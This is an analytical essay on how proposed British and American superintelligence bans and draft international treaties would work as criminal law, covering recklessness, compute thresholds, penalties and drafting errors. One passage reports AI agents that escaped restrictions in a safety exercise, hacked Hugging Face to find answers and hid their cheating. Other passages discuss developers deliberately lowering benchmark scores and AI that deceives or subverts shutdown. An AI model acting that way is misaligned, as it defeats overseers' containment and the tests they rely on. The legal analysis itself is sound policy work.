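English courts usually call people reckless only if they knew about a risk and took it unreasonably. The House of Lords, then the highest court, adopted this test for criminal damage in *R v G* in 2003, when it quashed the convictions of two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had set fire to newspapers behind a shop. The boys had been convicted under an older test, which also covered people who never thought about a risk that would have been obvious to a reasonable adult.

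Section 8 partly returns to the older approach. There must have been a substantial risk that the defendant's activities could develop or facilitate ASI. The defendant must then have gone ahead despite the risk, or failed to give it due consideration, when a reasonable person would not have done so. A developer who never thought about ASI could therefore be reckless. But it avoids the unfairness in the boys' case because the reasonable person has the same knowledge, expertise and resources as the defendant, so a jury would expect more of a large AI company than of a student.

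Section 8(2) makes the risk easier to prove by presuming a substantial risk whenever the defendant's activities have led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, or have a material connection with one. The prosecutor therefore does not have to call experts to explain how the work might have led to ASI.

The draft does not make clear whether a defendant could rebut the presumption of risk in section 8(2). Section 8(3), which deals with neglected precautions, applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", but section 8(2) has no such words. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the presumption of risk cannot be rebutted. However, the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to keep presumptions against defendants within reasonable limits, and British courts have often interpreted statutes to give the accused a chance to answer. A judge would probably do the same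 here, especially in a case that could end in a life sentence.

Even if the presumption stands, the prosecution has to prove that the defendant behaved unreasonably. Section 8(3) helps the prosecution if the developer neglected a precaution that regulations required. If the neglect happened at the time of the alleged offence and had a material connection with the risk, it is enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

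The court must also consider how foreseeable the risk was, whether the developer ignored warnings or test results, and any extra precautions it took voluntarily. These precautions can help a defendant accused of recklessness, but they are no defence to intentional development. Only measures meant to prevent ASI count, so filtering hacking manuals out of the training data might help the defendant, but a secure building to hold a finished superintelligence would not.

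A more basic weakness of the presumption is that it depends on whether a model's abilities improve, regardless of how capable the model is. A small model that went from hopeless to mediocre at hacking could trigger it, while the world's best hacking model would not if its developer left its abilities unchanged. General training could also trigger it, since a model that becomes better at programming may also become better at cyberattacks. The draft allows for this by requiring rules on abilities that carry over into precursor skills. If courts read "material improvement" broadly, most developers of new general-purpose models in Britain would have to show that they had acted reasonably.

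### A cybersecurity model that learns to attack

Suppose a company in Leeds trains a model to find and repair weaknesses in its customers' software. Regulations list cyberattack as a precursor skill and require monthly tests. Before training, the model can break into 5 of 100 practice networks without human help. It can break into 20 after one month and 45 after two. Experts would almost certainly call both increases material.

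The company's liability depends first on what its engineers were trying to achieve. If they rewarded the model for successful break-ins so that it could show customers where they were vulnerable, they designed the training to improve a precursor skill. They would be guilty of intentional facilitation even if the score had stayed at 5. The company's good purpose would not be a defence. Its customers' consent would probably not help either, because the definition concerns what the model can do, and a model that can break into networks with permission can usually do it without.

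Now suppose the engineers rewarded only successful repairs, but the attack score rose anyway because finding a security flaw and fixing it require much of the same knowledge. The engineers did not design the training to improve attacks, so the prosecutor would have to rely on recklessness.

At the end of the first month, the rise from 5 to 20 creates the presumption of substantial risk. The company still has a good argument against conviction if it had taken every required precaution and had no reason to expect the increase. If it pauses training at once and changes the method, a jury could easily find that it acted reasonably.

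If the company continues to 45, its position is much worse because it has ignored a test result. It could argue that a model that fails on more than half of its practice networks is far from able to defeat the army, and that any sensible competitor would have carried on. But if the presumption is final, the jury must accept that the risk was substantial when it decides whether carrying on was reasonable. Each further day of training would also count as a new offence under section 10.

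The company would not have protected itself by skipping the first monthly test and never getting the score of 20. Skipping the test would have been an offence under section 13, and also evidence of recklessness if the court found a material connection between the missing test and the risk. The British draft gives developers less reason than the 2024 CAIP bill to avoid the regulator, because staying ignorant makes a conviction more likely.

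### Failing to take precautions

Regulations would set the precautions. They would have to require developers to filter training data that might teach a precursor skill, avoid rewarding a model for showing one, and manage other abilities that could carry over into such a skill.

Before making the rules, the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament an assessment that describes the dangers the rules address, how each precaution would reduce those dangers, and why the rules go no further than necessary. The Home Secretary would review it at least every six months. Because the draft defines AI broadly, the rules could apply to small businesses with harmless products, but the burden on each developer must be proportionate to the risk.

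A developer who breaks the rules without reasonable excuse commits an offence, whether or not the breach was deliberate. An unforeseeable software fault that made a filter fail would probably be a reasonable excuse, but failing to switch the filter on because the team was busy probably would not.

### Why computing power does not create an offence

The draft has no threshold for training compute, whereas the MIRI agreement sets an upper limit of 10^24 FLOP. Under the draft, a developer in Britain could use a hundred times that amount without committing an offence on that ground alone, but could commit one with far less compute by trying to improve a precursor skill.

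The draft instead treats computing power as a "precursor resource", which the government would monitor. It measures computing power as the capacity of chips and other equipment built mainly for AI work, so the monitoring would show how much hardware a customer could use but not how much computation went into a particular model. The Home Secretary would choose which suppliers to regulate, starting with those that provide a large share of the country's capacity. These suppliers would have to record who their customers were, how much capacity each received and, if known, what it was for. They would also regularly report their total capacity and largest customers to the government.

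Every supplier, regulated or not, would have to report any customer it knew or suspected was using its equipment to commit an offence under the Act. A cloud company that failed to report a customer it suspected would owe a civil penalty, but that failure alone would not be a crime.

Without a compute threshold, the offences would not become outdated as training methods improved, but developers would have no number to check in advance. A company can calculate the FLOP for a training run before the run starts, but it can measure a rise in hacking skill only after some training has taken place. This is a considerable disadvantage in a criminal law, because people should be able to find out beforehand whether they are about to commit a crime.

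### Concealing information

Section 19 makes it an offence to mislead the government about information covered by the rules on computing power or precautions, or to destroy, alter or hide records that those rules require. The person must intend to conceal something relevant to the government's work under the Act. An employee who deleted customer records to free up disk space would not be guilty.

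The CAIP bill makes it a specific offence to deliberately lower a benchmark score. Section 19 of the British bill would cover this conduct only if the Home Secretary's regulations required developers to report or keep their test results. Without such a rule, a developer who trained a model to fail a hacking test might not have concealed any required information. The regulations should therefore require developers to report test results.

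Section 19 does not cover lies to an inspector either, because inspectors work under section 25. A prosecutor would have to argue that a false answer was a failure to give the explanation the inspector required.

### Inspections

The Home Secretary could send an inspector to a company that has duties under the Act, or to one where there are reasonable grounds to suspect an ASI or accelerant offence. The inspector could enter business premises, copy records and operate the company's AI systems, but could not enter private homes.

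Inspectors could also order the company not to watch or record their tests. This would stop developers from learning the questions and training their models to pass. The offence in section 25 covers disobeying several kinds of inspectors' orders, but not this one. Section 30 does cover it, because it applies to any requirement under section 25.

Sections 25 and 29 create offences but set no penalties. Section 30 repeats those offences and adds a penalty, so a careful prosecutor would charge under it. Section 30 also covers people who ignore a preservation notice, an order to keep data or equipment that may be relevant to an investigation.

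### Suspension notices and emergency directions

The Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice if they reasonably believed that a company had broken the Act or its regulations, or was likely to, and that continuing the activity would create a material risk of contributing to ASI. The notice could ban an activity or the use of particular systems, equipment or computing power. It could therefore become a crime to continue a training run that had been lawful, whatever its size.

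The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction even without a breach, provided they reasonably believed that a precursor skill in a company's system had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to national security, and that the direction was necessary to reduce the risk. In the Leeds example, a direction could stop the training even if the company had followed every rule. Emergency directions also partly make up for the weakness in section 8, because they depend on how capable a system is and not only on whether it has improved.

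The draft puts tighter limits on emergency directions than on suspension notices. An emergency direction must set out the evidence and can last no more than six months. To renew it, the Home Secretary must review the case and give Parliament reasons. The Home Secretary must also consider the effect on lawful business and whether a milder measure would be enough. A suspension notice must state its grounds and duration, but the draft sets no maximum duration and does not require any report to Parliament.

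The draft gives companies no right of appeal against either measure. They could still ask the High Court for judicial review, but judges would consider only whether the decision was lawful, not whether they agreed with it. A minister who wanted to stop a company for several years would find a suspension notice more convenient, as long as there was some reason to expect a breach. A time limit on suspension notices would remove this incentive.

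Failing to obey either measure is an offence unless the company has a reasonable excuse. A company that could not shut down a system because its supplier controlled the servers might have one. Disagreeing with the Home Secretary's assessment of the risk probably would not be enough, since companies could then ignore any order they thought mistaken.

### The text presented in September

Newly presented bills like Sobel's have a short title and a summary, but the full text may not have been tabled, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks legislation.

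The known differences from the May draft are small. ControlAI titled its draft the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, but UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists the bill as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, twelfth of 28 private members' bills due for second reading on 13 November. The purpose Stan quotes, to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", differs from the May wording only by a comma.

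Out-Law quotes a definition of ASI that refers to a system's "capability", where the May draft has "capabilities". This should make no legal difference, because under the Interpretation Act 1978 singular words in statutes normally include the plural. Out-Law also describes the same main parts as the May draft: a ban on development, controls on precursors, new criminal offences and a duty to seek an international agreement. Its description is too general to show whether ControlAI had corrected the mistakes in the May draft.

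### Drafting errors that could affect a prosecution

Several sections of the May draft refer to the wrong provision.

| Section | What it refers to | What the drafters probably meant | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6(3) | Material autonomy in "subsection (3)" | Subsection (2) | The definition of autonomy has nothing to apply to |
| 6(5) | Regulations under "subsection (5)" | Subsection (4) | Ministers could add accelerants without a vote in Parliament |
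| 18 | An offence under section 14(1) | Section 14, which has no subsections | Probably none |
| 20 | An offence under section 13(7) | Section 13(9) | The offence of neglecting precautions has no penalty |
| 25(2) | A duty under section 12(9) | Probably section 12(10) | Doubt about when inspectors may visit some suppliers |
| 34(3) | A reporting period defined in section 36 | Section 35 | None for the offences |

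The wrong cross-reference in section 20 is the most obvious threat to a charge. Section 20 attaches its fine to section 13(7), which requires the Home Secretary to review the assessment of precautions and creates no offence. The offence developers could commit is in section 13(9), which has no penalty attached, so a defence lawyer could argue that a court had no power to impose the fine. Correcting the reference would not be enough to make the fine usable, because section 20 also leaves the amount to regulations.

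ControlAI evidently intended to require both Houses to approve any new accelerant. But because of the error in section 6(5), the draft, read literally, leaves new accelerants under its default rule, which lets regulations stand unless either House rejects them. A minister could therefore make another field of research punishable by life imprisonment without MPs voting on it.

British judges can correct an obvious drafting mistake. In *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000), the House of Lords held that a court must first be sure what Parliament intended, that the drafters accidentally failed to achieve it, and what the provision would have said without the mistake. Lord Nicholls added that criminal statutes may call for a stricter reading, but a judge would probably still correct section 20, since section 13 contains only one offence and the intended reference is plain.

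The word "material" causes a harder problem, because sections 7 and 8 depend on a material improvement but do not define it. Section 13 treats an improvement as material if a relevant expert would consider it a meaningful increase in the skill, but that definition applies only "for the purposes of this section". A court could borrow it, but the defence could argue that the drafters deliberately confined it to the lesser offence. If that argument succeeded, the jury would have to decide what counts as material in a case that could end in life imprisonment. MPs could fix this at committee stage by applying the definition to the whole Act.

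## The American bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI

The US Ban Act would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy ASI. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had staff, rules and a process for reviewing models. The UK Security Bill has no such pause.

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary they released with the announcement, defined ASI and outlined the penalties. Sanders's office also put the full text and a longer section-by-section summary online, and *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on both. The definition of ASI seems to have narrowed between the announcement and the introduction.

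| | Summary of 3 September | Bill of 23 September, as Stan reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-performance test | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks | Beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks |
| Systems that could easily be modified to pass that test | Included | Not mentioned |
| Disempowerment test | Able to plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

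The sponsors probably raised the threshold for ASI from matching human cognition to exceeding it. Cappelletti, who received the bill first, and Roll Call also described ASI as AI that "exceeds" human cognition, and neither mentioned AI that only matches it. Journalists paraphrase, though, and one missing word can matter in a criminal statute.

A system is ASI if it meets either test. A model that outperformed people at nearly everything would be ASI even if it ran on an isolated computer and could not threaten anyone. It would not be ASI under the British draft, whose definition depends only on the power to defeat the state.

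### Whether today's models already count

The human-performance test depends on which humans the court uses for comparison. Neither the summary nor the press reports specify whether they are average adults, competent professionals or the best specialist in each field.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models at the end of 2026, would outperform an average adult at a very wide range of mental work, including programming, mathematics, translation and answering legal or medical questions. They would outperform the best specialists in parts of mathematics and programming but lose to them in many other fields. They are weaker at open-ended work, such as deciding which research question is worth pursuing or recognising that a first attempt was poor.

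Congress had not specified whether to compare a model with the average adult or with leading specialists, so the same product could be legal or illegal depending on the comparison used. Under the September 3 wording, a prosecutor who used the average adult would have a strong case that both models were already ASI. A defence lawyer who persuaded the court to use leading specialists, and to apply the later wording, would probably win.

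The stakes would be high for the companies, because the new department would supervise the destruction of ASI. The sponsors do not seem to want existing products destroyed. Sanders told reporters it was irresponsible to let companies make their products "even more advanced", which suggests he was worried about the next models. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and mentioned possible medical breakthroughs.

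Whether a model beats people at "most" tasks depends on how the tasks are counted. Suppose the department lists 100 mental tasks and a model beats people at 55 of them. It passes. But if someone merged twenty kinds of mathematics problem that it wins into one entry, it would lead in only 36 of 81 tasks and fail. The phrase "domains or tasks" makes this worse, since a model could lead in most tasks by leading in a few domains that contain many of them. Congress could solve both problems by having the department publish a list of tasks, a comparison group and a passing score before anyone could be prosecuted.

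The September 3 summary also covered systems that "can easily be modified" to reach human level. If the bill still contains that phrase, a developer could be liable for what a model might do after modification, as well as for what it can do now. Developers can improve a finished model by post-training it, connecting it to other software, or giving it more time to work on each answer. Companies that publish their models' weights would be most exposed, because anyone who downloads the weights can make these changes.

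American courts can limit a definition like this by resolving real ambiguities in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, or by striking down a law that is too vague to give fair warning. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court invalidated part of a sentencing law that made judges estimate the danger of an imagined typical version of a crime. A developer charged under the human-performance test could argue that it is just as vague because it relies on an imagined typical human.

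In the week the bill was introduced, President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" made it sound fake. His usage would not extend the ban to ordinary AI such as spam filters, because a court would apply the definition in the statute.

### The power to disempower humanity

The disempowerment test is closer to the British definition. The system must be able both to plan and to "execute" the disempowerment, so a chatbot that gave a terrorist a workable plan but could not carry it out would not qualify. The jury would have to rely on experts' predictions, as it would under the British test.

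The summary's example of "undermining" the US government could make the test much easier to meet, since a system that broke into a federal agency's network would undermine the government to some degree. But the summary gives undermining only as an example of disempowering humanity, so the damage would have to be on that scale. Stan, Cappelletti and Roll Call do not mention the example in their accounts of the introduced bill. If the sponsors removed it, there is likely to be less dispute over the test.

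### Precursor characteristics

Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office had earlier said the ban would cover systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

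In other accounts, these traits sound less like grounds for a ban. Stan calls a system's ability to change its own functions a warning sign to watch for. According to the September 3 summary, the new department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and supervise their removal. If the bill bans the traits outright, a company might commit a crime by building a system that has one, but if it treats them only as warning signs, the company would commit a crime only by defying the department, or perhaps not at all.

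An outright ban on systems able to deceive would be extremely broad. It would cover a chatbot that can bluff at poker or play a lying character in a story. The British draft avoids this problem by covering only the ability to manipulate with seriously harmful or dangerous results. The American wording on weapons is also broader. The British draft covers a system that can develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction, while the American bill would also cover one that makes a human designer more effective.

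The choice between a ban and a warning would have affected how the law treated an incident that the sponsors cited. In July 2026, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped their restrictions during a safety exercise. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find answers for their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating, so they had both deceived people and carried out an unauthorised cyberattack. Under an outright ban, OpenAI might already have been breaking the law when it ran the exercise, whereas a monitoring rule would have had the department step in afterwards and supervise the removal of those abilities.

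### The pause

The pause applies to AI systems trained on 10^25 operations or more, according to the section-by-section summary that Stan describes. A thousand H100 chips would take about 290 days to do this, at a cost of about $14 million at the rental price used earlier, $2 per chip-hour. That cost is far below the $1 billion floor in the 2025 CAIP bill. The threshold is also less than half the estimated computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The pause would therefore affect many companies besides the few at the frontier.

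Sanders's office presented the pause as a way to hold companies to their promises. Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Under those promises, each company would judge for itself when it had reached that point. The bill would instead set a numerical threshold, and the pause would begin at once.

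Because the pause covers development, companies could probably keep selling finished models that were not ASI. Post-training is harder to classify. If a company found that a model trained on 3 × 10^25 operations would help users make a nerve agent, and wanted to train it to refuse, the extra training would still be development of a system above the threshold, even if it took very little computation. The September 3 summary contains no exception for safety repairs, so the pause could leave a dangerous model on the market in its original state.

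Stan reports that the pause would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Both conditions are vague. Large government departments almost always have vacancies, so taken literally, the department might never be "fully" staffed. A president could prolong the pause by leaving senior posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and issuing very light rules. For comparison, the Department of Homeland Security took over most of its agencies in March 2003, about three months after Congress created it, but those agencies already had staff and rules. A department of AI would have to recruit many specialists from the companies it was pausing.

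Under the sponsors' summary, the new agency would write the safety rules needed to end the pause. It could therefore end the pause without another vote in Congress, even on terms that many members disliked. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, instead described the pause as lasting until Congress established the rules.

After the pause, the bill would require licensing, much like the 2024 CAIP bill. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The charter would give the department power over the whole company, while the CAIP permits applied to particular equipment, systems, weights and users. The ban on ASI would be permanent, so no charter could allow it.

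### Whether the ban and the pause carry the same penalty

Under the September 3 summary, a person who violated either the ban on superintelligence or the pause on advanced AI could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty". An engineer who trained an ordinary coding assistant above the threshold during the pause would therefore face the same maximum sentence as one who built a system able to destroy humanity. A year later, training the same coding assistant might be legal with a charter.

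The introduced bill may set different penalties for violating the ban and violating the pause. Cappelletti reported that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison "in some cases", which suggests that the maximum is lower in others. The phrase could also just mean that 20 years is a maximum and judges would usually impose shorter sentences. A lower maximum for violating the pause would make sense, because the pause is meant to give the government time to write rules for work that it may later allow.

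### Attempts to "violate or circumvent"

The penalties in the summary apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban or the pause. The United States has no general federal law against attempts, so Congress has to provide for them in each offence. Courts usually require proof that the defendant intended to commit the crime and took a substantial step towards it. A company that reserved ten thousand chips, prepared its data and started a forbidden run could be guilty even if a power failure stopped it after an hour.

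Read literally, the phrase covers only attempts, so it would not apply to someone who created ASI by accident. The sponsors presumably meant to punish completed violations too, and a full statute would normally include them explicitly.

The word "circumvent" is meant to cover people who obey the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose. For example, a company could train two models on 6 × 10^24 operations each and then merge their weights. Each run would be below the threshold, but the combined model would have used 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A company might also have a foreign subsidiary train the model and send back the weights.

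Unless the US Ban Act clearly limits what counts as circumvention, a hostile prosecutor might apply the term to a company that stops at 9 × 10^24 operations because the law allows it. Federal banking law deals with a similar problem. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to split up a deposit for the purpose of evading the report, but a shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 because that was the day's takings is innocent. The US Ban Act could likewise punish anyone who divides or relocates a training run for the purpose of evading the pause.

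### The missing fault element

The September 3 summary states no fault element beyond whatever "attempts" and "circumvent" imply, and Cappelletti and Roll Call report none for the introduced bill. If the statute has none, the long sentence would make the presumption that Congress meant to require guilty knowledge much stronger here than for the CAIP misdemeanours. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a man with an unregistered machine gun was guilty only if he knew his rifle could fire automatically. By the same reasoning, prosecutors would probably have to prove that a developer knew about the abilities that made its system illegal, though they would not have to prove that it knew the law.

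The pause would be fairly easy to enforce, because developers plan and record the computation in a large training run, and an engineer could hardly use 10^25 operations without knowing it. The ban would be much harder to enforce, because a company may not know what its model can do until well after training. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July. During that time, it might have had a good defence to a charge of knowingly running a banned system, but it would have lost that defence if it had kept the system running after reading the logs.

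This tempts developers to avoid testing, as the monthly tests in the 2024 CAIP bill do, because a developer who does not test cannot have the knowledge required for a conviction. Section 8 of the British draft reduces the temptation by allowing a conviction for recklessness. The American sponsors could do the same, or at least treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as federal courts already do when a defendant suspects the truth and takes active steps to avoid confirming it.

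### Sponsors, supporters and progress

Sanders is an independent senator from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Their announcement does not credit any outside group with drafting the bill, whereas ControlAI openly wrote the British one.

The endorsements Cappelletti reported came from individuals, including current employees of AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, said the most likely result of the current path was an existential catastrophe. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but did not endorse the ban.

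The bill would also require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and the September 3 summary adds export controls. The domestic ban and pause would not depend on such agreements, though Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without one.

The bill seems to have made little progress since September. No further sponsors or committee action appear to have been reported by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) listed the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act as the three serious frontier AI bills before Congress on 4 December. It did not include the US Ban Act. All three listed bills would put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block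 dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released an advanced model, much as the US Ban Act would after its pause.

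## What draft treaties forbid and whether they require states to punish people

A company barred from building superintelligence in London could move the work to a country with no such ban. The UK Security Bill would require ministers to seek an international agreement to prevent this. Private groups have already drafted several such agreements. Two of the most detailed, written two years apart, both cap training at 10^24 FLOP. The drafts differ much more in what they require states to do to people who exceed the cap.

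### Four strengths of clause

A treaty can deal with the conduct of private people at four strengths.

- In a promise not to act, the state undertakes not to do something itself. Government laboratories must comply, but private companies can carry on.
- In a promise not to permit, the state also undertakes to stop companies and individuals under its authority. It can choose the means, which might be licences, inspections or cutting off a building's electricity.
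- A duty to penalise requires the state to impose some penalty on people or organisations that break the rule. A civil fine would be enough.
- A duty to use criminal law requires the state to make the conduct an offence, so that prosecutors can charge the person responsible.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest kind of clause. In Article I, each state promises never to develop or use chemical weapons. Article VII then requires each state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention forbids to states, "including enacting penal legislation with respect to such activity". It also bars the state from permitting such activity anywhere under its control and requires it to extend its criminal law to its citizens abroad. A British chemist who made nerve gas in a country with no law against it would therefore still commit a crime in Britain.

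The International Court of Justice treated prevention and punishment as different duties in its 2007 ruling on Bosnia's case against Serbia under the Genocide Convention. It found that Serbia had broken both duties in relation to the genocide at Srebrenica. By the same reasoning, a state can promise to prevent illegal training runs without promising to punish anyone for them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses the weaker wording, obliging states to "prohibit and prevent" the making of biological weapons without mentioning criminal law.

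Even when a treaty requires states to use criminal law, the severity of the penalties and how soon they become law can depend on each state. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets no sentence, so Britain chose its own maximum of life imprisonment. More than twenty years after the convention took effect, dozens of its members still had not passed complete implementing laws.

### The compute cap treaty of 2023

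Miotti and Wasil's treaty sets two compute thresholds. Above 10^24 FLOP, which it calls the Moratorium Threshold, states must prohibit all AI systems, civilian or military. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers and users must show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. The treaty also bans human-level AI and superintelligence at any amount of computation. The member states would review the upper threshold every year to keep pace with better training methods.

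The prohibition covers a system's "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use", with no exception for systems that already exist. Training GPT-4 took roughly twenty times the permitted computation, according to the outside estimate mentioned earlier. An office worker who asked it to draft a letter would therefore be using a forbidden system, and the state would have to prohibit that use. If the state copied the clause into a criminal statute, millions of customers would become offenders. The clause's breadth would matter less if the state enforced it through orders to AI companies.

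The treaty's definition of FLOP has the opposite fault because it counts only operations on 32-bit numbers, whereas developers now do most of their training with less precise 16-bit or 8-bit numbers to make the arithmetic faster. On a literal reading, the definition would exclude almost all the operations in a huge 16-bit training run. Diplomats could settle the point by agreeing on what the drafters meant, but a criminal court would find it harder because judges usually resolve real doubts about an offence in the defendant's favour.

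Each state undertakes to take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty and accepts responsibility for imposing its own regulations on developers whose work could threaten national or global security. Neither clause mentions penalties for people who break the ban. States must report to the UN Security Council anyone they suspect of developing a highly dangerous system, so the Council could consider an engineer's conduct. The treaty obliges states not to permit the banned work, but no state would have a duty to put the engineer on trial. It would enter into force sixty days after the second state ratified it, and any member could leave on six months' notice.

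### A student competition and the limit of 500 million parameters

Another 2023 draft would ban models with more than 500 million parameters. It probably came from a student contest run by the Campaign for AI Safety, an Australian group, because its main clauses closely match those the organisers told entrants to include. The contest brief, *Student competition for drafting a treaty on moratorium* (2023), asked for a treaty based on Yudkowsky's article "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down".

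The draft's author is harder to identify. The Campaign for AI Safety received 43 entries, and every student who followed the brief would have included the 500-million limit, so that clause does not identify the author. The campaign posted all the submissions online (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023). It gave first prize to a team that included Neil Arven F. Tiozon, Jayson B. Corregidor and Anna Czarina C. Lee, second prize to Ketan Aggarwal and third to Kanishk Kumar Singh. The draft may be one of these winning entries, but its match with the brief does not show that.

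The limit is very low. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had about 1.5 billion parameters, three times as many. The rule of thumb from the start makes it possible to compare this limit with a limit on computation. A model with 500 million parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens of training text would take

6 × (5 × 10^8) × (2.4 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^21 FLOP,

which is too little even to need reporting under the MIRI drafts. A parameter limit is easier to check than a FLOP limit, since an inspector can count the parameters in a finished model without knowing how anyone trained it. But it is a poor measure of danger, because developers can make a small model much more capable by training it for longer or on better data. The brief tried to close one loophole by applying the limit to "combinations of models" as well.

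The brief went further on punishment than any of the better-known drafts. It required a provision on passing national laws that criminalise the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most mental tasks) or superintelligence. This duty to use criminal law is comparable to Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it covers less than the AI treaty's bans. For example, a state would have to forbid a company from training a model with 600 million parameters, but would not have to make that a crime, because nobody could plausibly call such a model superintelligent.

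### Audits and a power to pause

The conditional AI safety treaty has no fixed ban. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies threats to humanity, first proposed it in 2024. *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (Otto, 2025) announced a paper that reviewed earlier proposals and set out the treaty's terms. The treaty would require strict oversight of development above a compute threshold, including audits of the models, their security and the company's management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

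The Existential Risk Observatory wanted the treaty to cover public and private developers and military and civilian models, and thought it would be effective only if both the United States and China joined. As outlined, states would promise not to permit development once the institutes had ordered a pause. States would have to make these orders binding in their own law, since the institutes could not themselves imprison anyone or shut down a company's computers. The Observatory's announcement describes no penalty for a developer who ignored an order to pause.

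If a state criminalised disobedience, the offence would be fairly simple to prove because, as with the CAIP felony of defying an emergency order, the company's managers could hardly claim not to know about the order. The weakness is that nobody has a duty to stop until the audits detect the danger.

The *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation* appears in a footnote to the Observatory's announcement, next to a proposed framework convention and a plan for a multinational AI consortium. The footnote doesn't include the treaty's training limit or any rule on penalties, so there is too little information to place the treaty on the scale.

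### The training limits in the MIRI drafts

MIRI's two drafts are the most detailed. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the full text of the earlier one with commentary. That draft defines ASI as AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Article IV sets limits that apply long before AI reaches that level.

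| Training run | Rule in the MIRI treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The state reports the run in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The limit on post-training deals with models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. The drafters counted between 50 and 100 models trained on more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. States could not realistically stop people from using these models, but they could stop large modifications. The treaty therefore counts any further training of an older model as post-training. A thousand H100 chips would reach the limit in about three days.

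Both limits apply to each run, and the treaty does not add successive runs together. A company could improve an old model in ten rounds of 9 × 10^22 FLOP without breaking the post-training limit, though the total would be nine times that limit. The state would have to report each round to the agency, which could order a pause if it saw worrying abilities. A statute that created an offence would still need a rule for adding up runs on the same model.

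The treaty counts FLOP more carefully than Miotti and Wasil's does. It uses either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total operations in the format the developer used, whichever is higher. According to the notes on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained largely in 8-bit arithmetic, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit. The drafters set the limit below the frontier to leave a margin for better training methods. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

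In an emergency, the head of the agency's technical staff could lower the limits immediately for thirty days, after which an executive council would have to approve the change. Acting this quickly is useful for safety but makes criminal penalties harder to design. If a company is allowed to train with up to 10^24 FLOP and has used 8 × 10^23 when the agency cuts the limit to 5 × 10^23, its engineers have done nothing wrong, and no fair statute could punish them for computation they have already used. National laws could refer to the agency's current limits, but they should criminalize only training that continues after the developer has received notice of the change.

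### Restricted research

Because better training methods weaken a compute limit over time, Article VIII of the MIRI treaty restricts five kinds of research:

- improvements to the methods used to create frontier models that would make the models more capable or AI more efficient;
- methods for training across many scattered sites, or on consumer hardware;
- approaches to AI other than machine learning;
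- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The agency would either ban each restricted activity or class it as controlled, meaning that researchers could do it under monitoring. Its Research Controls division could revise these classifications as the field changed.

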